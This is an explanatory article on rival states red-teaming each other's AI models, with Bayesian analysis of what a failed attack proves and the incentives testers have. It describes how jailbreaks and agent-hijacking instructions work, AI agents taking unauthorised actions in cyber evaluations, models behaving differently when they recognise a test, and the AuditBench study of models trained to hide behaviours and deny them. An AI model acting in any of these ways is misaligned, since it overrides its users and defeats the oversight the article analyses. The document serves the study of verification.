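# Red-teaming of a state's AI models by a rival state's own experts

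## What is red-teaming by a rival state, and has any state agreed to it?

Rival red-teaming is the testing of one state's artificial intelligence models by experts who work for a state that distrusts it. The experts try to draw something dangerous out of the model, get past its developer's protections, or catch it misbehaving, and they report the results. Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of the most advanced models comes from the companies that build them or from those companies' home governments, and officials in Beijing and Washington have little reason to believe safety reports from each other's companies. If a rival's own experts attack a model and fail, the rival has at least learned something about it without having to trust the other side.

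As of late November 2026, no treaty provides for such testing. The United States and China, the two states for which the idea matters most, have gone no further than discussing comparisons of how each tests its own models.

### Terms

The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to continue a piece of writing and can now also write software. When a developer connects a model to tools that let it browse, run code or send messages, it becomes an agent. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model (an open-weight model). Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through a website or programming interface (a closed model).

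Red-teaming takes its name from Cold War exercises in which the red team played the Soviet side. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes red-teaming a language model from evaluating it. Red-teamers think like a bad actor and search open-endedly for problems, while evaluators score the model using question sets, puzzles and simulations. The two overlap in practice and, according to the paper, share a weakness. Both depend on observing how a model responds to people's prompts, and nobody has time to prompt a model this large in every way that might matter.

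A self-report is a set of test results that the developer or its government publishes and that outsiders have not reproduced. It may be honest and careful. A null result means that testers did not find the flaw they were looking for, whether they worked for the developer or a rival.

Two common methods of attack are jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make a model give help its safeguards should refuse. For instance, the user may disguise a request for a weapon recipe as fiction or split it into harmless-looking parts. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a field, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. In agent hijacking, the user is the victim, and the attacker plants instructions in data that the user's agent will read. For example, an agent that sorts its owner's mail may open a message telling it to forward the last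 ten invoices to a stranger, and do so.

### Three things a test may be about

Testers may want to know what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, or whether it has harmful tendencies of its own. A single report can cover all three questions, and readers easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

Anthropic's recent models show the difference between a model's abilities and its safeguards. In April 2026 the American company announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes as a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. A tester who asks Fable for an attack on a server and gets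 a refusal learns that the safeguards blocked the request, but not whether the underlying model could have produced the attack.

Testing a model's tendencies requires yet another method, because the tester must not ask for the harm. The tester gives the model an ordinary task, leaves it an opportunity to overstep, and watches what it does. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) says that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests leading models from several countries, reported in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber evaluations. The tests caused no known harm. Dong also notes the persistent problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

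Which of these a rival cares about depends on what it fears. If it fears that the other state will use the model against it, it will care about the model's abilities. Safeguards hardly matter in that case, because the state that owns the model can have them switched off. If it fears that criminals or terrorists anywhere will use the model, safeguards matter a great deal. If it fears an accident that starts in the other country and crosses the border, it will want to know about the model's tendencies. So even a thorough test that found no jailbreaks would not address a defence ministry's main worry.

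### What the tester may touch

Access runs from a text box to the developer's archives.

- Prompts only. The tester types and reads the replies, as a customer does. The developer may leave its usual filters on or supply a version without them, and a test of ability needs the second.
- Output probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. A tester who sees these numbers can calculate that a model would give one particular dangerous reply once in a million tries. A tester who sees only text would need something like a million tries to come across it. The numbers also show whether a small change of wording has made a refusal less likely, which lets an attacker improve a jailbreak step by step.
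- Fine-tuning. The tester trains the model further on examples of its own choosing, which can wear away a habit of refusing and show what the model is able to do without it. A developer can offer this on its own servers without handing over the weights.
- Full weights. The tester can do all of the above unobserved and can also look inside, recording the model's internal activity or calculating directly which input would push it towards a given output. Nobody can take the weights back afterwards.
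- Training records. These are the data, the logs and the intermediate versions of the model. They show what went into the model as well as what comes out, and a tester who suspects a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present) would want them most.

### Forms the testing could take

In the simplest form, a state downloads a rival's open-weight model and attacks it on its own machines, without needing anyone's permission. American government testers have examined Chinese models this way. MacCarthy and Schonander write that China's models are almost all open source. However, this method covers only what the developer chose to publish, and a downloaded copy lacks any filters that the developer runs on its own service. Users can also modify the model without the developer's knowledge, so the version that does harm may be one that no tester has seen.

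Testers query closed models remotely, sending prompts from home to the owner's service, either openly by arrangement or quietly through an ordinary account. Either way, the prompts reach the owner's servers. An owner that recognises the testers can study their methods, and in principle can give them a different model from the one other customers get. It can also shut them out, and this can happen quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable's release, the American government sent Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount.

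In supervised on-site testing, the rival's experts would work in a room and on machines controlled by the tested state, under rules about what they may run and what they may take away. They could in theory fine-tune the model or inspect its weights without a copy leaving the building. Arms inspectors have long worked under rules of this kind, known as managed access. This form of testing would require the most from both governments.

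American experts can obtain most Chinese models without asking permission, but Chinese experts need the consent of the company and, since June, of the US government to examine the strongest American models.

### Who has proposed it, and in what terms

Very few people have proposed rival red-teaming outright. The closest published suggestion comes from Shoker and colleagues at OpenAI's geopolitics team and the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote about military AI in March 2024. They drew on confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as exchanging missile-launch notices that Cold War adversaries took to make themselves more predictable. They argue that without testing, states could bluff about what their AI can do. They suggest that states could hold red-team exercises privately, in pairs or larger groups, much as diplomats hold war games, so that participants see a model's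 behaviour for themselves in a controlled setting. If trust grew, the parties might later swap red-team prompts and questionnaires about training data.

They add that the exercise would show a model's outputs and would be less likely to reveal how the model was built, and that this tradeoff between openness and secrecy already has wide support. They cite a public event at the DefCon hacker convention in 2023, where AI companies let attendees attack their models. This is weak evidence for red-teaming between rival states, because the companies chose the terms, the event was domestic, and the attendees did not work for a hostile intelligence service.

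Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that no outsider has verified. She thinks rivals can cooperate before they trust each other, whereas diplomats usually want to rebuild trust first. She cites the seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections of the Cold War, which meant that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. For AI, she wants replicable tests run by third parties, and cryptographic proofs that something happened that reveal nothing about a model's weights. She says verification should be continuous, independent and "jointly designed", but she does not ask for either side's experts to test the other's models.

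Proposals in the United States are more modest. In a Brookings Institution commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want American and Chinese officials and technical experts to tell each other how they test models for a short list of dangers before release, including by red-teaming. Following the researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, they want the two sides to seek a shared understanding of risk and best practices for reducing it. They insist that the exchange should not be a negotiation, so neither side would adopt a test in return for a promise from the other. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel" action. Others want more from the talks. The former Biden official Chris McGuire hopes for constraints on both countries' AI, with heavier ones on China's, and the analyst Paul Triolo hopes for agreed red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think both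 are out of reach until long, regular contact has restored some trust.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to Mythos. The company's programme for sharing the model with defenders has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but it includes no Chinese institution. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend their systems, but like Triolo, they call the idea "politically radioactive" and would keep it off the agenda.

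Related research examines how states might verify an AI treaty. Akash Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), compared ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres, and grouped them partly by whether the suspected state has to let anyone in. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), argued that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist. Such inspections check whether a state is keeping to a limit. Rival red-teamers would instead assess how dangerous a finished model is, which cannot be determined by counting the chips in a data centre.

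### Where diplomacy stands

An earlier attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The present effort began when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to the reporter David Lawder, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the American side on the subject, said at the time that he doubted there would be any such talks if China were leading the technology race, and that the United States would put in its own best practices and values.

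In September Bessent proposed a channel for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting to move from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports, from the White House's account, that the leaders agreed to set up the channel when Xi visited the White House later that week. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told the reporter Laurie Chen that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents together would be an important start.

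Testing first appeared in official statements on 10 November, in a speech Bessent gave in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the prepared remarks, in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to swap "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" that developers have not yet released. He said the two sides had agreed on the incident channel, but he described the exchange on testing only as something he expected. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the Treasury's release, also lists the exchange among things the two sides expect. A report on the same evening from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive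 relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue and its purpose of guarding against shared risks but not the exchange on testing. The omission may mean nothing, since this is a short report of a gala dinner.

Even a full exchange would cover only testing practices, such as lists of dangerous tasks, ways of scoring answers, rules for how long testers should keep trying, and thresholds above which a developer holds a model back. A government can share all of these without letting any foreigner prompt its models. The recipient would understand the other side's self-reports better and could object to weak methods, but it would still depend on those reports. Open-weight models are a partial exception. Once Chinese testers explain how they tested one, American testers can download it and repeat the test, though Chinese testers cannot do the same with Mythos 5.

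Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent listed among the main achievements an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when they would be negotiated or how they would apply. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's report that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control. None of these accounts mentions an arrangement for testing models or a visit by either side's experts. Three days before the presidents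 met, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad.

It is also unclear whom either government would send. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that help govern frontier AI, including CAISI, the government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST. It finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for negotiating with China to reduce risk. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but the process is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. Responsibility is similarly unclear in China, where many ministries and security services are involved.

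## How much more should a failed attack by a rival convince us than a reported result?

A failed attack by a capable rival should count for much more than a developer's report that it found no serious flaws, because developers' own tests often miss them. How much more depends on how likely the rival is to find a flaw if one exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate the difference from that likelihood.

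### The calculation

Suppose the Chinese government wants to know whether an American model has a serious flaw, such as a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. Before any testing, it puts the chance at 0.4. Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, and a probability of 0.4 means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

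The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the result if the flaw exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the flaw doesn't exist. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence that the flaw doesn't exist.

Now suppose the developer publishes a clean self-report. Assume that a model without the flaw always gets a clean report and that a model with the flaw gets one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 1 = 0.9, so the odds of a flaw fall from 2:3 to 1.8:3. The government learns almost nothing from the report, because the probability of a flaw falls only from 0.4 to 1.8 / 4.8 = 0.375.

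An honest developer can have a 90% chance of reporting a clean result on a flawed model. Developers often test with fixed sets of harmful requests, and a widely used one, AdvBench, has 520. If a flaw shows up on one such prompt in 5,000, the chance of missing it on all 520 is (1 − 1/5,000)⁵²⁰, or about 90%. Kaur (2026) calculates similar figures in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that misbehaves on one in 10,000 has a 95% chance. Deliberate misreporting would make a clean report even more likely. Scher and Thiergart, in their survey of verification methods, judge that self-reported evaluations give "very little confidence" on their own.

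Suppose instead that the government sends its own experts, who have a 0.7 chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and they find nothing. A flawed model would produce this result 30% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3. The odds of a flaw fall from 2:3 to 0.6:3, or 1:5, and the probability drops to about 0.17. The developer would need about eleven independent clean self-reports to lower the probability as much. Reports from one company using the same tests aren't independent, so the next ten would add little evidence to the first.

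Everyone who accepts the 0.7 should use the same likelihood ratio, but people who start with different suspicions will still reach different probabilities. A government that thought the flaw had a 0.1 probability of existing would lower that to 0.03, while one that started at 0.8 would lower it to 0.55 and still think the flaw more likely than not. So a null result could reassure an ally and leave a rival unconvinced without either of them reasoning badly.

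### Flaws the search cannot reach

The figure of 0.7 assumes that the experts could find any flaw by probing. Some flaws may be out of reach, such as a backdoor whose trigger nobody could guess. If half of the possible flaws are like this, the experts' overall chance of finding a flaw is half of 0.7, or 0.35, and they would find nothing in a flawed model 65% of the time. A null result then lowers the odds only to 1.3 to 3, and the probability to about 0.30, so it has less than half the effect it would have if the experts could reach every flaw.

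Searching harder and still finding nothing lowers the probability only slightly. If a second, independent team of the same quality also finds nothing, the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Even a perfect search of everything within reach leaves it at 0.25.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same kind of limit in legal evidence, archaeology and cryptography. A small chance that the whole procedure had failed made high confidence very difficult to reach. Some analyses of the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime left out this chance and so underestimated the rate of missed errors by a factor of as much as 2⁸⁰.

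Kaur derives how much evidence a decision needs from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If a government thinks that trusting a flawed model would be 100 times worse than distrusting a sound one, it should trust the model only when the odds of a flaw are below 1:100. Four independent failed searches, each with a 0.7 chance of finding a flaw if there is one, would lower the odds from 2:3 to about 1:185, which is enough. But if half of the flaws are of a kind the searches cannot find, the odds can never fall below 1:3, and the government would need some other kind of evidence.

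If the tested state gives the testers a different model from the one it uses, they cannot find the real model's flaws. Scher and Thiergart write that outside evaluations now depend almost entirely on trusting developers not to act as adversaries. Rival states would be foolish to rely on that trust, so they would need a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

### Finding a flaw and failing to find one

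If the testers get a working weapon recipe out of the model, the flaw exists, no matter how many earlier attempts failed or what anyone believed beforehand. No number of failed attempts can prove that the model has no such flaw, because the next prompt might work.

The success does have to be real. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks by searching replies for certain strings. When the researchers read the replies, they found that most were refusals that quoted the harmful request. According to the paper, scorers of this type flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless replies. If 10 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, the scorer flags 9 of them and 297 harmless replies, so only about 3% of the reported jailbreaks are real and the count proves very little. A single harmful reply is strong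 evidence if someone has read it and can reproduce it, and the tested state can check it by running the same input several times on its own machines.

A null result can only put an upper limit on how common a failure might be. Doctors can quickly estimate this limit with the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

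If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. For 520 prompts without a failure, the limit is a little under 0.6%.

The rule works for surgeons because the next patient is much like the previous ones and complications aren't deliberate. Neither assumption holds for attackers, because the next attacker is not much like the previous ones and is trying to make the model fail.

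One assumption is that the trials are independent. A skilled attacker uses each reply to write the next prompt, so a hundred prompts may amount to a single attempt in a hundred steps. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. The 3/n shortcut no longer applies with one trial, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 95% on the attack's success rate. A method that works 19 times out of 20 could still have failed this once. Ten failed campaigns by separate teams that shared nothing would lower the limit to about 26%.

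The other assumption is that future inputs will resemble the tested ones. Criminals look for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random, and they can share what they find. A jailbreak that makes up one in a billion possible prompts would almost never turn up in a random sample, but anyone could use it once someone had written it down. Kaur makes the formal point that a clean result on the testers' inputs puts no upper limit on the rate of harm under anyone else's unless something links the two sets.

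Even for a large null result, the number of trials, n, can be hard to define. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a contest in which outsiders tried to jailbreak a Claude model guarded by a prototype set of filters. They could earn up to $15,000 for getting detailed answers to ten forbidden questions by any method. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. If each person is a trial, the rule of three puts the share of such people who could succeed below about 1.6%. If each hour is a trial, it puts the success rate below about 0.1% per hour, but hours of work by the same person are not independent. Even the 1.6% figure would allow up to about 16 successes among 1,000 similar attackers, and one would be enough if that person published the method.

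The rule of three remains useful when a rival is worried about accidents, such as an agent overstepping while doing ordinary work. Nobody is choosing inputs to make the agent fail, so testers can sample ordinary tasks. Three thousand independent tasks without an incident would put the rate below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, as long as the model doesn't behave better because it has recognised the test. Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks overlook how well the benchmarks detect common failures. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, its chance of getting through 299 without misbehaving is below 5%.

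### Who learns from the null result

The testing state, the tested state and everyone else start with different information and receive different evidence. The table continues the example, leaving out unreachable flaws. It assumes that the testing state keeps half of the flaws it finds secret, perhaps to use them later, so when the model is flawed, outsiders will hear "we found nothing" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. It also assumes that the tested state has already run a search as good as the rival's and found nothing, so it puts the probability of a flaw at 0.17 before the rival begins.

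| Audience | Evidence it receives | Chance of a flaw before | Chance after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing state | Its own experts' failed search | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Third states | The testing state's announcement | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tested state, announcement only | The rival's announcement | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Tested state, reading the prompts | The rival's failed search, seen on its own servers | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

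A failed attack should convince the testing state most. It knows who searched, how long they spent and which tools they had, and that its own experts aren't hiding a discovery from it. The tested state learns less because it had already searched for flaws itself, and the figures overstate the rival's contribution, since they treat the two searches as independent. If the rival's experts use the same methods as the developer, they will mostly miss the same flaws. The tested state learns more from rivals who work differently, and more still when they test on its own servers, where it can see whether any of the prompts succeeded. It can't observe the testing when a rival downloads an open-weight model and attacks it at home.

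For third states, the result depends on how much they trust the testing state. A government that was sure the announcement was honest, and accepted the 0.7, would also fall to 0.17. One that thought the testing state would always keep its discoveries secret would stay at 0.40. Third states also have reason to doubt the 0.7, because they can't see how hard the experts tried. If the testing state announces a success and releases the input, however, any government with access to the model can try it. Rival red-teaming can therefore persuade third states that a model is dangerous much more easily than that it is safe.

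### Measuring the chance of detection

All of these figures depend on the detection probability, and testers are bad at estimating their own. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a report of zero events.

The search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows what can happen when the estimate is wrong. Ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders and heard nothing. French investigators later asked a team of search analysts to estimate where the wreck was, given that this and other searches had failed. The analysts used the same rule as in the example above (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*). They multiplied the probability of each location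 by the chance that the searchers would have missed the wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to one.

The team tried to be cautious in estimating the chance that the ships would hear the beacons. Manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved too optimistic in earlier searches, so the team capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9, allowed for the possibility that the crash had destroyed one or both beacons, and arrived at 0.77. But the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal. Both beacons had probably failed, so the real chance of hearing them was close to zero. The team had also drawn a second map that assumed the beacons were dead, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. The 2011 search found it within a week.

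Testers of AI models can measure how likely they are to find a flaw by searching models in which someone has planted one. Kaur calls this a positive control, and says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the flaw. Kaur argues that without that rate, nobody can weigh a null result.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) carried out a large experiment of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each version learned one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and learned not to confess it. An AI agent then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was hidden. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tools.

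With ordinary chat access, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. In the running example, where the chance of a flaw starts at 0.4, a failed search would lower it to 0.30 with the basic agent and to 0.22 with the best tool.

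The average detection rates hide large differences between behaviours. The basic agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. A null result would therefore lower the chance of the animal-welfare behaviour from 0.4 to about 0.04, but the chance of the deferential one only to 0.33. Detection also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool detected up to 87% of behaviours planted by training the model on documents describing them. It helped much less when they had used example conversations instead, and hardly at all when they had also used the stronger training against confession. Testers therefore need a separate detection rate for each kind of flaw, because a single figure such as 0.7 is at best an average over the kinds that someone thought to plant.

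The experiment probably makes the agent look better than a real tester would. The agent knew that there was something to find, and it was not penalized for nine wrong guesses. A rival's experts would not know whether the model had a flaw, and a false accusation could have serious consequences. They would need to be tested on a mix of unaltered models and models with planted flaws, to measure how often they raise false alarms. By Kaur's figures, if testers report a flaw in 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw from 0.4 to 0.07. If they report flaws in 85% of sound models, finding nothing lowers it only to 0.31.

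Rivals would also have to decide who plants the flaws. The tested state could hand over several altered copies of its model and some clean ones without saying which is which, but it would be tempted to plant easy flaws so that a later null result looked more impressive. The testing state could plant its own flaws in an open-weight model at home, but it would then have to assume that its experts do as well against the foreign model as against the practice one. Kaur warns that they will do worse if the foreign model detects the test and changes its behaviour.

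## Does a rival have reason to search hard and report truthfully?

A rival usually has reason to search hard, but it may have no reason to tell anyone else what it found. Planted flaws can show how good a testing team is when it tries, but not how hard its government will make it try against a real foreign model, or whether the government will report the team's findings truthfully. Both depend on what the government stands to gain.

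A government that tests a rival's model can report a real flaw, exaggerate it, invent one, or conceal one to use later. The government knows which it is doing, but the tested state and third states have to work it out from the announcement and whatever they can check themselves.

### Reporting a real flaw

In 2026 both governments had a use for bad news about each other's models. In a July opinion piece, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that the State Department had told American embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. The Defense Department and other agencies already banned them from government systems, two House committees were investigating them, and some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban them from every government device. CAISI tests Chinese models for this same government. Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall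 Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor what users do.

Money is also at stake. A confirmed flaw would help anyone arguing for a ban on Chinese models. MacCarthy thinks Washington might want a ban partly to protect American AI companies from competition. He says Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding application Cursor use Chinese models, and he cites an estimate that Chinese open models have more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

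A state may also report a flaw to protect itself. If a jailbreak would help terrorists anywhere make a biological weapon, the testing state is safer once the developer has fixed it. But the fix also improves a competitor's product for free, and the report shows the competitor how the testers work.

An honest report of a real flaw has little to fear from checking, since others can replay it.

### Exaggerating

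An audience that wants bad news will reward a finding that sounds worse than it is. A government could exaggerate even if every sentence in its report were true. It could run twenty tests and publish only the three worst results. It could attack a downloaded model without the filters that the developer's customers get, and leave that detail out. Or it could call a reply a weapon recipe when any chemistry textbook contains the same information.

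People who handle software flaws know this problem well, because AI tools now find far more flaws than anyone can fix. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at the American cybersecurity agency CISA (a different body from CAISI), said in October that most of them "can be safely ignored" and that he needs to see proof before telling anyone to act, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. A flaw can also be more serious than it first appears. His team used an advanced model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only knock a service offline, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. An alarming rating may therefore be honest, but readers need to see the evidence behind it to judge.

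*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) analyses a decision-maker who relies on two informants with opposed interests. Both know the facts and can exaggerate, but lying harms the liar, for example by damaging its reputation, and bigger lies do more harm. The decision-maker would learn nothing from them if lying did the liar no harm, and everything if lying were impossible. Between these extremes, each informant sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates in its own favour. When their reports conflict, the decision-maker knows that at least one is misreporting and that the truth lies between them, but she can't always work out where, and she sometimes chooses wrongly.

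A government choosing between a developer's account of its model and a rival's would be in a similar position. It might be worse off, because Vaccari's informants know everything, while neither the developer nor the rival knows all of the model's flaws.

The best protection against exaggeration is to require the testing state to publish every test it ran, the raw replies, and the results of the same tests on its own models. Outsiders can then see which results it chose to emphasize.

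### Fabricating

Inventing a flaw brings the same rewards as finding one, without the work of searching. Suppose a government would gain 20 if others believed an invented finding and lose 60 in credibility if they discovered it was false. If the chance of being caught is r, the government gains on average only if 20 × (1 − r) is greater than 60 × r, which means r must be below one in four.

For a prompt that supposedly jailbreaks an open-weight model, r is close to 1, because anyone can download the model and try it. A dishonest tester could train the model to misbehave and present the altered copy as the original. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes, would expose the switch.

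A tester that can modify the tested state's system could plant a flaw and then announce it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists a partner inserting backdoors into systems it reaches through joint work among the risks of cooperating with a rival. Comparing fingerprints of the weights taken before and after each visit would reveal any change to them.

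Fabricated findings are harder to expose when the model is closed, because only the owner can be sure of running the version that was tested. The owner can also fix a real flaw overnight and then claim that the prompt never worked, which could make an honest tester look like a liar. Rivals would therefore need an agreed way to preserve the tested version and settle disputes.

### What economists assume about interested informants

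Courts learn from prosecutors and defence lawyers, though neither is expected to be impartial. Two economic models explain when this works, and both rely on evidence that the decision-maker can check.

In the simplest case there is one informant, who can hide evidence but can't forge it. Imagine a developer has a safety score between 0 and 10. If buyers assume that a hidden score is average, 5, every developer with a higher score will publish it. Buyers then realise hidden scores are below 5 and assume 2.5, so developers between 2.5 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the worst score stays hidden. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and what the informant wants may not need competing informants.

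Milgrom and Roberts found that a decision-maker may need little prior knowledge or suspicion if competing informants' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side has reason to reveal what the other hides. When their interests are less opposed, competition isn't generally enough to inform a naive decision-maker.

Rival red-teaming breaks two of these conditions. Buyers know that the developer has a score, but nobody else knows whether the rival has found a flaw, so buyers can't treat the rival's silence as an admission. The developer and the rival also may not have opposing interests in disclosure, because the developer may hide a known flaw to protect sales, while the rival may hide it to use against the developer's country.

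Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get people to look for information, whereas Milgrom and Roberts considered informants who already have it. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which a decision-maker can move in one of two opposite directions or leave things as they are. For example, a government might approve a foreign AI model for its hospitals, ban it, or keep the present restrictions. Evidence for each change exists with probability α. Someone who spends effort K looking for it finds it with probability q if it exists, so each search succeeds with probability x = α × q. The decision-maker can't see how hard anyone tried and can only tie rewards to the decision.

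The arithmetic favours two searchers with opposite goals. Take α = 0.5 and q = 0.7, so x = 0.35.

- With two searchers, each gets a reward if the decision goes its way, which happens when it finds evidence and its opponent doesn't. The chance is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. A reward of K / 0.23, about 4.4K, is enough to make the search worthwhile.
- A single searcher looking into both sides gets a reward if the decision changes in either direction. Searching one side changes the decision 35% of the time. Searching both changes it 45.5% of the time, because evidence on both sides cancels out. The second search adds only 10.5 percentage points, so the reward must be at least K / 0.105, about 9.5K.

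If x reaches 0.5, a second search by the same person adds nothing, and no reward of this kind will induce it.

Nobody has to pay a rival state's experts to act as advocates and look for reasons to reject an AI model, because their government already wants those reasons. But a rival might lose interest when its findings are unlikely to change a decision. Beniers and colleagues point out that once one side has found evidence, the other may no longer be able to win the decision it wanted, and so may stop searching. Similarly, American testers would gain little by finding another reason to keep Chinese models out of the Defense Department, which already bans them. Findings that bear on whether American companies may use those models are worth more, because that is still undecided.

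In the version they use, Beniers and colleagues assume that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. A prompt that produces a harmful reply fits this assumption well because others can try it, although they may have to run it many times since a model's replies vary. A claim that a model would help a novice make a pathogen fits poorly, because confirming it takes specialists and perhaps a trial with people, and the evidence may be too dangerous to publish. A claim that a model has no flaw doesn't fit at all, because there is no evidence to present.

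### How long would a rival search?

Suppose a testing state puts the chance of a serious flaw at 0.4. Each week of searching costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A confirmed finding is worth G. The state should search for another week as long as

p × 0.2 × G > 1

where p is its current estimate of the chance that the flaw exists. Each failed week lowers p by Bayes' rule. After one week it is 0.4 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.35.

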